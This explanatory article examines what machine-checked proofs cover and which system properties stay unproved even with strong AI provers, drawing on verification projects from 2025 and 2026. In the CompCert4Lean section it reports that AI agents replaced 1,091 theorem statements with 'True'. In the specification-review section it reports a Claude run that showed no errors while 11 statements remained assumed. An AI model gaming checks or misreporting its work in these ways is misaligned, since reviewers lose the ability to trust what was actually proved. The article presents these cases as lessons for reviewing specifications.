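# System properties that resist formal verification even with strong AI provers

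## What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. Testing checks a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) dates Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948 and describes the field's aim as replacing case-by-case testing with proofs that a computer can check. For decades, writing those proofs took so much work that people mostly verified only small, critical pieces of software. By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of that work for real programs, which makes it practical to ask which properties would remain unproved even if finding proofs took almost no effort.

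### A five-line program

The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n and leaves the total in s.

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

A proof about the program needs a *specification*, the precise mathematical statement of what a system must do or must never do. Here the specification could be that if n is zero or more at the start, then s = n(n+1)/2 whenever the program stops. Specifications for programs that run and finish commonly take this form, assuming one relation among the variables at the start and asserting another at the end. The condition on n is needed because with n = −3 the loop never runs and s stays at 0, while the formula gives 3.

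The proof also needs a *model*, the mathematical description of the program, machine and surroundings that the proof is about. In the simplest model, variables hold whole numbers of any size, lines of code run in order, and nothing outside the program accesses its memory.

Checking the cases one by one would never end, because n can be any number. The proof instead uses an *invariant*, a fact that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Here a step is one pass through the loop, and the invariant is that s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n. It holds at the start, when s and i are both 0. Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass raises i to i+1 and adds that new value to s, which gives i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, the same formula with i+1 in place of i. The pass runs only if i < n, so the new i is still at most n. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n, so i = n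 and s = n(n+1)/2.

Finding the invariant takes most of the thought, because a true fact is often not enough. In this program s never goes below zero, but "s ≥ 0" alone is not an invariant, because a single pass from s = 0 and i = −5 would make s negative. The program never reaches that state, and the proof has to include a fact that rules it out.

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language in which every step follows from a fixed rule. A *proof checker*, such as the kernel of Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a small program that accepts or rejects the proof. An *AI prover* is an AI system that writes proofs for such a checker. Most of its attempts can be wrong without affecting the final result, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

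A machine-checked proof still depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people say it means. McCarthy's list of possible failures still applies: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the proof checker may be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. The checker is the least worrying of these, because it is a single program to which people can devote a great deal of care. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, took the same view of the AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released that October, seeing less danger in bugs in Lean than in Lean checking a different theorem from the intended one.

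### Kinds of property

The specification above is a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens, in this case that the program never stops with the wrong total. This technical sense is narrower than safety in ordinary speech. A property is a safety property exactly when every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch that already shows the violation. A program that loops forever satisfies this specification because it never stops with a wrong total.

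Excluding that requires proving a *liveness property*, which states that something good eventually happens, in this case that the program stops. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later, so the proof needs a different kind of argument. If n starts at zero or more, n − i is a whole number that never goes below zero, and each pass lowers it by one, so the loop must end. Some properties, such as confidentiality, compare several runs with each other and are neither safety nor liveness properties.

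Large systems need to be verified in layers. *Refinement* is a proof that a simpler description of a system allows every behaviour of the detailed system. For example, a loop that adds the integers from 1 to n and stores the total in s refines the one-line description "set s to n(n+1)/2". Anyone verifying a larger program that contains the loop can then reason about that line instead.

*Model checking* automatically explores the states of a model, usually within finite bounds, to find violations. A model checker could check the program for every n up to 1,000 and would return a failing run if there were one, but the result would not cover n = 1,001. Engineers often use model checking first because a failing run is easier to learn from than a failed proof attempt.

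### The three questions

The same program can fail to produce the right total on a machine that stores s as a signed 32-bit number, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The total for n = 65,535 is 2,147,450,880, which fits, but the total for n = 65,536 is 2,147,516,416, which is too large. The proof contains no mistake, but its model allows numbers of unlimited size and the machine does not. This difference between the model and the real machine or environment is called the *model gap*.

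The *specification gap* is the difference between what the specification requires and what people wanted. If the specification had required only that s never be negative, a program that sets s to 0 and stops would pass.

So there are three things to ask about any property that someone hopes to prove:

1. Can it be stated?
2. Does the model match the machine?
3. Can the proof be found?

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, divides the difficulties of reasoning about security in much the same way, but splits stating a property into two steps. People must first know which properties they need, then express them faithfully in a formal language. The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, shows why the first step is difficult. The library could fetch and load Java objects from a server, and an attacker who controlled the logged text could choose the server. The need to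 rule this out was easy to see afterwards.

One project can contain both errors of statement and errors of modelling. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces keeps the meaning of the source. Böhme reports that Kang and colleagues found two bugs in it. The proof did not rule out the first because the specification was incomplete, or the second because the proof relied on an axiom that was false in practice.

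Suppose an *ideal prover* could find, with negligible effort, any proof short enough to be checked. For the five-line program, it would return the argument above. Given a 32-bit model, it would instead find that the specification fails, and could prove that too. But somebody has to supply the 32-bit model. If the model has unlimited numbers, the prover proves the theorem about unlimited numbers, and the machine still gets n = 65,536 wrong. The prover also can't tell from a weak specification that the customer wanted a stronger one.

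An ideal prover would make models and specifications easier to work on. Verification engineers leave detail out of models partly because it makes proofs longer and harder, and an ideal prover would mostly remove that reason. It would also make it practical to test a specification by trying to prove the consequences they expect of it. Engineers would still have to learn from other sources what the hardware does and what the customer meant.

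### Limits that bind every prover

Rice's theorem is probably the most common reason given for thinking that verification must fail in general. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem* (2022), a course handout, states it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of programs. Suppose that at least one machine has a property P, at least one lacks it, and P depends only on a machine's behaviour, meaning which inputs it accepts. Then P is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every machine whether it has P.

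The proof shows that a procedure for deciding P would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Assume that a machine that accepts nothing lacks P, and let A be some machine that has it. (If the assumption is false, use the opposite property instead.) To find out whether a machine M halts on an input w, build a new machine that first runs M on w and then runs A on the new machine's own input. If M halts, the new machine behaves like A and so has P. If M never halts, the new machine accepts nothing and so lacks P. Deciding whether the new machine has P would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

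The online essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives a similar result for reachability. It shows that no program can determine, for every program and every set of starting states, whether a run ever reaches a particular state. Many safety properties have this form because they require that a run never reach a bad state.

The theorem concerns a single procedure that must handle all possible programs. It does not show that any particular program's correctness is unprovable, and the five-line program above plainly has a proof. Engineers are in a much better position because they choose the program. They can require that it come with a proof, or that its programmers keep to a restricted style that makes proof feasible, and reject everything else. If a proof fails, they can rewrite the code.

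By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has P, where P is any nontrivial property of what a program computes. If a proof system proved only true statements, had proofs a machine could check, and contained for every program either a proof that it has P or a proof that it lacks P, an algorithm could decide P by listing all proofs in order of length until it found one of the two. Any proof system that proves only true statements and has machine-checkable proofs is therefore incomplete, because it leaves some true statements about programs without a proof.

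Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on incompleteness supplies an example of a program whose behavior a given proof system cannot prove. The program searches through all the proofs of a system strong enough for arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program runs forever, but the system cannot prove this, although a stronger one can. Such programs take deliberate effort to construct. People who write ordinary software have some reason to expect it to work, and a correctness proof is largely that reason written out in full. No theorem guarantees that such a proof can always be carried out in Lean, but incompleteness gives no grounds for expecting it to be impossible for a particular file system or flight controller.

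A proof can also exist but be too long for any checker. Gödel's method gives artificial examples here too: a sentence which states of itself that it has no proof shorter than a trillion trillion symbols is provable in a consistent system, but only at that length or more. A more common example is a proof by cases. Two 64-bit variables have 2¹²⁸ joint states, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any checker to go through individually. A good invariant can shrink the same proof to a page, so the length of a crude proof is no evidence against a short one. Checkers can also already handle long proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the two came with about 73,000 and 440,000 lines of Lean. Later sections cover complexity results that make the concern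 about length more specific for neural networks and programs with several threads.

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Whether it can quickly find proofs of reasonable length is a specific case of this question. Gödel raised this case in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave their yes-or-no questions to it.

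P versus NP was still open in late November 2026. On 24 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long some search problems must take to solve, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December, warned readers not to expect AI to settle the problem soon.

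Whether P = NP has limited bearing on verification. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds every short proof, but this doesn't determine how hard it is to find a proof for any particular program. If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, something close to the ideal prover would exist, but it would still need a specification and a model of the system.

### Fetzer's argument

The model gap became the subject of a bitter public dispute in 1988, when the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program verification* in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. Fetzer (1988) argued that the notion of verifying programs rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. In his view, people can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but a running program is part of a physical, causal system, and knowledge of physical systems comes from experience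 and is never certain. He concluded that no deduction can completely guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory.

Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that one can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. (Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment", which dropped out of the version quoted in the dispute.)

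Ten researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since people in the field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware, and objected that his argument would also invalidate most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that he had never called verification useless, and that he objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

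The logician Jon Barwise published a calmer reply later that year, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He granted that a proof is about a mathematical model, and he used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it models. But all applied mathematics has this limit. Engineers calculate the loads on a bridge from a model of the bridge, and the calculation is still useful. Barwise thought that models of computers were in better shape than most, because people build computers and understand fairly well how they work. He was more worried about modelling a computer's surroundings. A model of the whole system has to include its users, with their beliefs and habits, and he wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is easy by comparison.

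McCarthy made a similar distinction with a program that directs aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right instructions for its inputs is a mathematical question. Safe landings also depend on sensors, radios and pilots following instructions, so safety can be proved mathematically only within a theory of how those behave.

Fetzer's claim, taken literally, also has a quick refutation. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observed that any program, running on any hardware, provably meets a specification that is true whatever happens. That is correct, but it does not apply to the specifications anyone cares about.

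Unlike a proof, a test exercises the real machine, but only on the runs that somebody tried. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) gives the example of fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Anyone who concludes from a clean result that the software is free of memory errors is assuming that in use it will never reach a state the fuzzer missed. That assumption is almost certainly false for any program of real size.

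Fetzer was right that a proof establishes properties of a model, not of the physical machine. But his argument applies equally to every program and every property, so it cannot help anyone judge whether a particular model is close enough for a particular purpose, which requires evidence about the machine.

### The fine print

Murray and van Oorschot discuss the same gap. Toby Murray had worked on the proofs of seL4, a small operating-system kernel and one of the best-known verified programs. The two point out that no attack can refute a sound proof, because the proof is about a model of the system. Row-hammer, for example, is a hardware effect in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours. If an attacker uses it against a verified system, the theorem is still true, because in the model, only a write to a cell can change that cell.

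They compare such assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy and sort them into three kinds. *Environmental assumptions* are conditions that the installer can arrange. For example, the proof that seL4 prevents unwanted information flow between partitions requires delivery of device interrupts to be off, so drivers must poll their devices. *Attack-model expectations* concern what an adversary can do. Khakpour and colleagues proved that instructions on ARMv7 processors keep separate processes isolated, but their model has no clock, so the proof covers only attackers who cannot measure time. *Domain hypotheses* are beliefs about things the installer cannot control, such as whether memory chips work as specified.

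Working out exactly what a proof establishes and assumes is hard even for experts. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. The ARM model behind Khakpour's proof is around 7,000 lines long, and some of the proof's assumptions are visible only there. For example, ARM's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they may vary from moment to moment, but the model represents them all by one fixed value. Whether such a model is accurate enough depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot judge the fixed value harmless for proving isolation. But the same model could be used to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, and that proof would be worthless as evidence about any real chip.

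A proof can miss a flaw because its model omits part of the machine. The information-flow proof for seL4 took 3.5 person-years and was complete in November 2012. The team warned that it might miss a channel through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a channel on the platform they had verified. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when switching between threads, so one thread could conceivably signal to another. The team then turned to a more detailed model of the ARM instruction set and used proof to search for similar state. An ideal prover would greatly speed up that search, but it could find only state that the detailed model includes.

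Researchers can also change a system in order to prove something about it. When Dowling and Paterson analysed the network protocol WireGuard, they added a message so that standard proof techniques would apply. Their theorem is about the altered protocol, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the proof possible.

Murray and van Oorschot still see practical value in proof despite these problems. They quote Gerwin Klein, who led the original seL4 verification, as saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves auditors with the assumptions to examine. They could not say how much a proof is still worth when one of its many assumptions turns out to be false. They expected it to keep some of its value but knew of no way to measure how much.

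## What AI provers have proved about real software

The seL4 kernel shows how much work verification took before AI. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), an online summary, reports that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, few organisations could fund the verification of anything bigger than a kernel.

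In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change the economics of verification, and within a year it had. Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people had stopped asking how to prove something and now asked "what is left that we can't prove?" Two projects from the autumn of 2026 did a lot to prompt that question.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

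The method starts from existing fuzz tests. A fuzzer reaches a library through an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. For a library that reads image files, the entry point might pass the bytes to the image decoder and ignore the result. The fuzzer reports any input that crashes this code.

The team proved a theorem about every input up to a certain size, rather than only the inputs the fuzzer tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion or a memory-safety error (an access to memory the program isn't allowed to use). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far more than any fuzzer could try.

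Reusing fuzz tests also let the project cover so many libraries. Writing a specification normally takes an expert who understands the code, and the people who wrote the fuzz tests had in effect done that work years earlier. But the resulting specification is weak. For example, an image decoder that turned every picture upside down would satisfy it. The theorem covers more where the entry point contains assertions. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, proving that the assertion never fails proves that the round trip works for every input in range.

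Claude's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a comparatively simple family of processors, rather than their source code. In outline, they resemble the proof of the five-line program in the previous section. The state now consists of the processor's registers and memory, the model defines how each instruction changes them, and each loop needs an invariant strong enough to show that every read and write stays within the program's own memory.

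Keles gives two reasons for working on binaries. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about what the compiler produced. Also, one model of the processor works for programs in every language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model of each language, which is usually more complicated than a model of the machine.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the same total, but Keles speaks of a billion lines. Nobody is going to read proofs of either length, and nobody needs to as long as the theorem statements and the model are sound.

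Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them years old. Trying to prove that a program never crashes can expose such bugs, because the proof is impossible if any input crashes the program. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies only to the patched version, not to older copies still in use.

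Each theorem is about one RISC-V binary, built from one entry point and the library code it calls. A web server that uses the same library is a different binary, most likely compiled for x86 or ARM, and it may call functions that the entry point never uses. The theorem doesn't cover the server, but it is good evidence about it, because a memory error in the C source would usually show up on both processors.

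OpenNET also reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib compression format. This specification is much stronger because it covers what the code computes as well as whether it crashes. The proof was possible because someone had already written down what the code should compute, which nobody has done for many libraries.

### The Signal protocol

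On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents that had proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), describes proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. Like Anthropic's, these proofs are about machine code, in this case for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture found in most phones.

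The properties are a good deal more ambitious than not crashing, since they concern what an attacker can learn or fake. They cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake by which two people who have never communicated agree on a secret key, and its design is meant to protect today's conversations from someone who records them and acquires a quantum computer later. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that:

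- the handshake keeps its key secret;
- an attacker cannot pass off a message as coming from someone else (authentication);
- stealing the current keys does not expose earlier messages (forward secrecy);
- after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys (post-compromise security).

They describe these as the first proofs to connect guarantees of this kind to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The WireGuard proof in the previous section, by contrast, covered a protocol that the researchers had altered to make it provable.

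The verified binary is a small command-line program, not the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it is linked with libsignal to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proofs leave out key generation, which is a substantial exclusion because an attacker who could guess the keys would defeat every guarantee on the list.

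One agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification. People have to trust the specifications and processor model, which total about 26,000 lines, but not the about 6.5 million lines of generated proof.

Published accounts disagree about the length of the proof. The technical paper reports 6.5 million lines of machine-checked Lean proof code generated by the agents, and counts the trusted lines separately. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock 2026) reports "over six million", citing DeepMind, which is evidently the same count rounded down. The one-sentence summary attached to DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri 2026), gives "over three million" without saying what that includes. The paper's figure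 is preferable because the paper defines what it counts.

The paper has nine authors, six from Google DeepMind and three from elsewhere in Google, and the work took four weeks. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The team also put two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the test version violated one of the security theorems, which is some reassurance that the theorems are strong enough to exclude real mistakes.

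All of this depends on assumptions about cryptography, which differ between the paper's two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography, in which an encrypted message can be read only with the right key. It limits the attacker to a fixed list of moves, such as intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. The attacker can exploit any flaw in the protocol's structure but no weakness in a cipher. The result about the handshake's secrecy against future quantum attackers comes from a symbolic proof.

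A computational proof assumes less, since the attacker can be any efficient program. It shows that any such program that broke the protocol could be turned into one that breaks a building block, such as the encryption scheme, and it assumes that the building blocks are secure. According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs consider only attackers without a quantum computer.

A better prover could in principle remove the remaining assumption. But proving that the public-key methods in such a protocol resist every efficient attacker would also prove that P ≠ NP, so the assumption stands for now. Of all the conditions on these two results, this is the clearest example of a missing proof.

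### What the proofs cost

The best figures on human effort come from two smaller projects. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. A tool called Aeneas translates the library's Rust code into Lean functions, and AI agents prove things about those functions. The following steps, adapted from one of their examples, reduce a number x to its remainder on division by 3,329 without doing a division:

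```
quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
x = x - quotient * 3329
```

The first line multiplies x by 1,290,168, which is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, then divides by 2³² and drops the fraction. The specification assumes x starts below 6,658, which is twice 3,329. In that range the quotient is 0 if x is below 3,329 and 1 otherwise, so the second line subtracts 3,329 exactly when it should. The proof must also show that no multiplication overflows 64 bits and that the subtraction never goes below zero, because either can make Rust code panic, meaning stop with an error. Lean's automation handles a function this small by itself. The agents are used for larger functions, whose proofs require inventing loop invariants.

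Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust in this way, using 237,000 lines of Lean. They proved that the code never panics and computes what the published cryptographic standards require. Early in the project, verifying a single layer of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm. Ho and colleagues decline to give a productivity figure because their tools were improving at the same time as the agents.

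The remaining human work is mostly specification. The team transcribes each standard into Lean line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two, and runs the transcription on official test data. The team also trusts more software than the binary projects do, including the Rust compiler and the translation into Lean.

| Work | Code | Formal text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 per line |
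| Ho and colleagues | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean | 14 per line |
| Anthropic and Theorem (one binary) | 18,000 RISC-V instructions | 600,000 lines of Rocq | 33 per instruction |

These ratios are only roughly comparable, partly because the Lean figure includes specifications. But a line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so the machine-code proofs are by far the longest relative to the source they cover, and they establish the weakest of the three properties. When people wrote the proofs, nobody would have chosen to write such long ones for such a weak property.

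The other project concerns CompCert, the verified C compiler from the previous section. Its first verified version took about three person-years of work over five years. In *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one expert directing parallel AI agents moved the core of a much larger recent version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The original modules had 149,038 lines, and the expert and agents closed all 4,908 proof obligations in the port. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work.

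A port is much easier than a first proof, because the definitions, the theorems and a complete argument already exist. But it can still introduce errors that a proof checker won't catch. The first audit of the translated definitions found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had replaced with "True". Lean would have accepted meaningless proofs of all of them. The team caught this by comparing the statements with the Rocq originals before starting on the proofs.

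Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent improve the finished compiler, which did require new proofs. In 24 hours of active work, GPT-6 Astra produced a version whose compiled programs ran 11.7% faster than those of the original CompCert on a set of small tests, with the correctness theorem intact. The same agent achieved a 2.3% speedup with the Rocq version. Either result would once have required a research project, but the comparison between Lean and Rocq is weak evidence because the agent made only one attempt in each language.

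Paraskevopoulou guided Claude through a proof that one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq, preserves the meaning of programs. The proof is about 6,000 lines long and took 94.5 hours. Claude used an existing proof for a closely related stage as a template, and that proof had taken experts several months.

None of these provers is the ideal prover of the previous section. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on an unmodified Anthropic model. It settled 597 of 600 problems in one established benchmark of software proofs and all 189 in another. They then generated harder problems from Rust solutions to programming puzzles, and the system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, with half an hour for each. The puzzles are small, and much of the difficulty comes from details a mathematician would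 ignore, such as fixed-width numbers, array bounds and type conversions. We can't tell from half-hour attempts how many more a longer search would prove, but the results do show that proofs about ordinary code were not always quick to find in 2026.

### Convenience or difficulty?

Proofs about whole binaries have so far assumed a single thread, static linking, fixed memory, and bounded input, and have relied on a model of the processor and operating system. Some of these conditions were chosen to save effort and could be removed with more work. Others reflect problems that a stronger prover would not solve.

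Static linking was a convenience because it copies all the library code a program uses into its binary, so the binary under study is the whole program. Most programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and which versions they get depends on the computer. A proof could include the loader and particular libraries, but it would need a longer model and would apply only to computers with those versions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first comparable proof for x86 a week after Anthropic's was announced, and that proof also relied on static linking.

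The 64 MB limit on input is also mostly a convenience, though it can hide real bugs. It rules out problems with very large numbers. The proof doesn't need it to keep the number of cases down, as model checking needs its bounds, because the proof doesn't go through the cases. Suppose a program reserves four bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total as a signed 32-bit number. The total overflows when the input reaches 512 MB, but a theorem about inputs under 64 MB is still true. Whoever installs the program can make the limit harmless by rejecting longer inputs before they reach the program.

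Fixed memory is harder to classify. If the model gives a program a fixed amount of memory and that amount is enough, the proof doesn't have to cover failed requests for more. On a real computer, other programs compete for memory and requests do fail. An ideal prover could handle a model in which any request might fail, but it would refute the correctness claim for many programs because their programmers never planned for such failures. In those cases the obstacle is the program itself, which needs to be rewritten.

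Restricting the proof to one thread makes the model easier to write and the proof easier to find. When several threads share memory, between any two steps of one thread, another can change the data it is using, and on modern processors the changes may appear in different orders to different threads. The restriction is common. Anthropic and Theorem's programs are single-threaded, and Aeneas does not support concurrency.

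Even with a strong AI prover, a proof about real software depends on a model of the processor and operating system. Keles points out that both must still be trusted when the compiler no longer has to be. The risk of modeling errors depends partly on the processor, and Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. The operating system may be the more likely source of errors, because a program receives all outside input through it. For example, a Linux program that asks to read 1,000 bytes from a network connection may receive only 300. If reads in the model always returned the full 1,000, an AI prover could correctly prove that the program never crashes in that model, but the real program could crash the first time the network was slow.

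## Checking that the theorem says what was wanted

A proof checker only checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, so people have to review the specification separately to make sure it describes what they wanted. As AI provers take over writing proofs, this review becomes a larger share of the remaining human work.

### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in order, meaning that whenever i < j, the number at position i is no larger than the number at position j. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. An AI prover could prove in a line or two that this function meets the specification.

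The specification therefore has to connect the output to the input. It can do this by requiring that the output be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both. A list of numbers has exactly one rearrangement that is in order, so this condition and the ordering condition together determine the output. Requiring only the same length would let the function return the right number of zeros, and requiring the same length and the same set of values would still let [3, 1, 3] become [1, 1, 3].

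A sorting function may meet its specification and still not be what the customer wanted. For example, a function that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, but it can be too slow to use, because a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. The specification may also allow more than one correct order if the items are records, such as people sorted by age. Somebody has to decide whether people of the same age should stay in their original order.

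### How to review a specification

A reviewer can skip the proof but has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on, about 26,000 lines for the Signal proofs.

Mathematicians faced the same task in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers, many with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives tests for such code, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the claim made in words. Of the roughly 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily have assumed so.

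Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles, because a proof file is no evidence until the checker has accepted it. Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Trying to prove a theorem exposes some mistakes in its statement. Buzzard gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and the statement can't be proved. Failed proofs often expose statements that are too strong, but making a statement too weak only makes it easier to prove, so reviewers should mostly look for mistakes that weaken it.

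After the definitions, a reviewer has to check the assumptions. Some are conditions written into the theorem. Others are axioms, which the checker accepts without proof, or gaps that the prover has marked as unfinished (in Lean, with the word "sorry"). Lean can list the axioms and gaps behind a theorem, but someone has to read the conditions. A tool can report no errors even when a proof relies on unproved assumptions. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude verify a linked list written in Rust. The final run reported 45 items verified and no errors, but the proof still contained 11 statements that Claude had assumed without proving, down from 75. All 11 concerned the connection between the chain of links in memory and the mathematical list it was supposed to represent.

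If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, the theorem is *vacuously true*. It applies to nothing, and the checker will accept any conclusion. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from research on AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 45. The AI system translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. The surest way to rule this out is to find one concrete case that meets all the conditions. A reviewer can also ask an AI prover to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone.

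Another check is to look for a wrong program that satisfies the specification, like the empty-list function. Good candidates are programs that return nothing, return their input unchanged, always report an error or never stop. Versions of the real program with old bugs put back, as in the Signal project, are also good candidates.

Finally, the reviewer checks the specification against tests. If the specification can run as a program, its results should agree with examples with known answers. Testing the real system also matters, because the system may fail on a case that the theorem's conditions exclude.

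### Eleven missing instructions

All of these problems turned up in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system made by Succinct Labs. SP1 runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so others can check the result without repeating the computation. It records each instruction as a row of numbers, and the certificate shows that every row satisfies certain polynomial equations. The equations must allow only rows that describe what a real RISC-V processor would do.

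In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified this in Lean for 62 RISC-V instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, rechecked the theorems and found complete, correct proofs for 51. The other 11 had the following problems.

| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI | The conditions contradict each other, so the theorem is vacuous |
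| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The theorem describes loading one byte instead of two or four, and the proof is unfinished |
| LB, LBU | The theorem is right, but the proof is unfinished |
| LD, LUI, AUIPC | There is no theorem |
| JALR | A condition excludes valid inputs |

The SLTI error arose when somebody copied text from a related instruction and left in a condition that a flag be 0, while the theorem also required that flag to be 1. The corrected theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had handled SLTI properly all along. But before the correction, a programmer could have broken SLTI without any proof failing.

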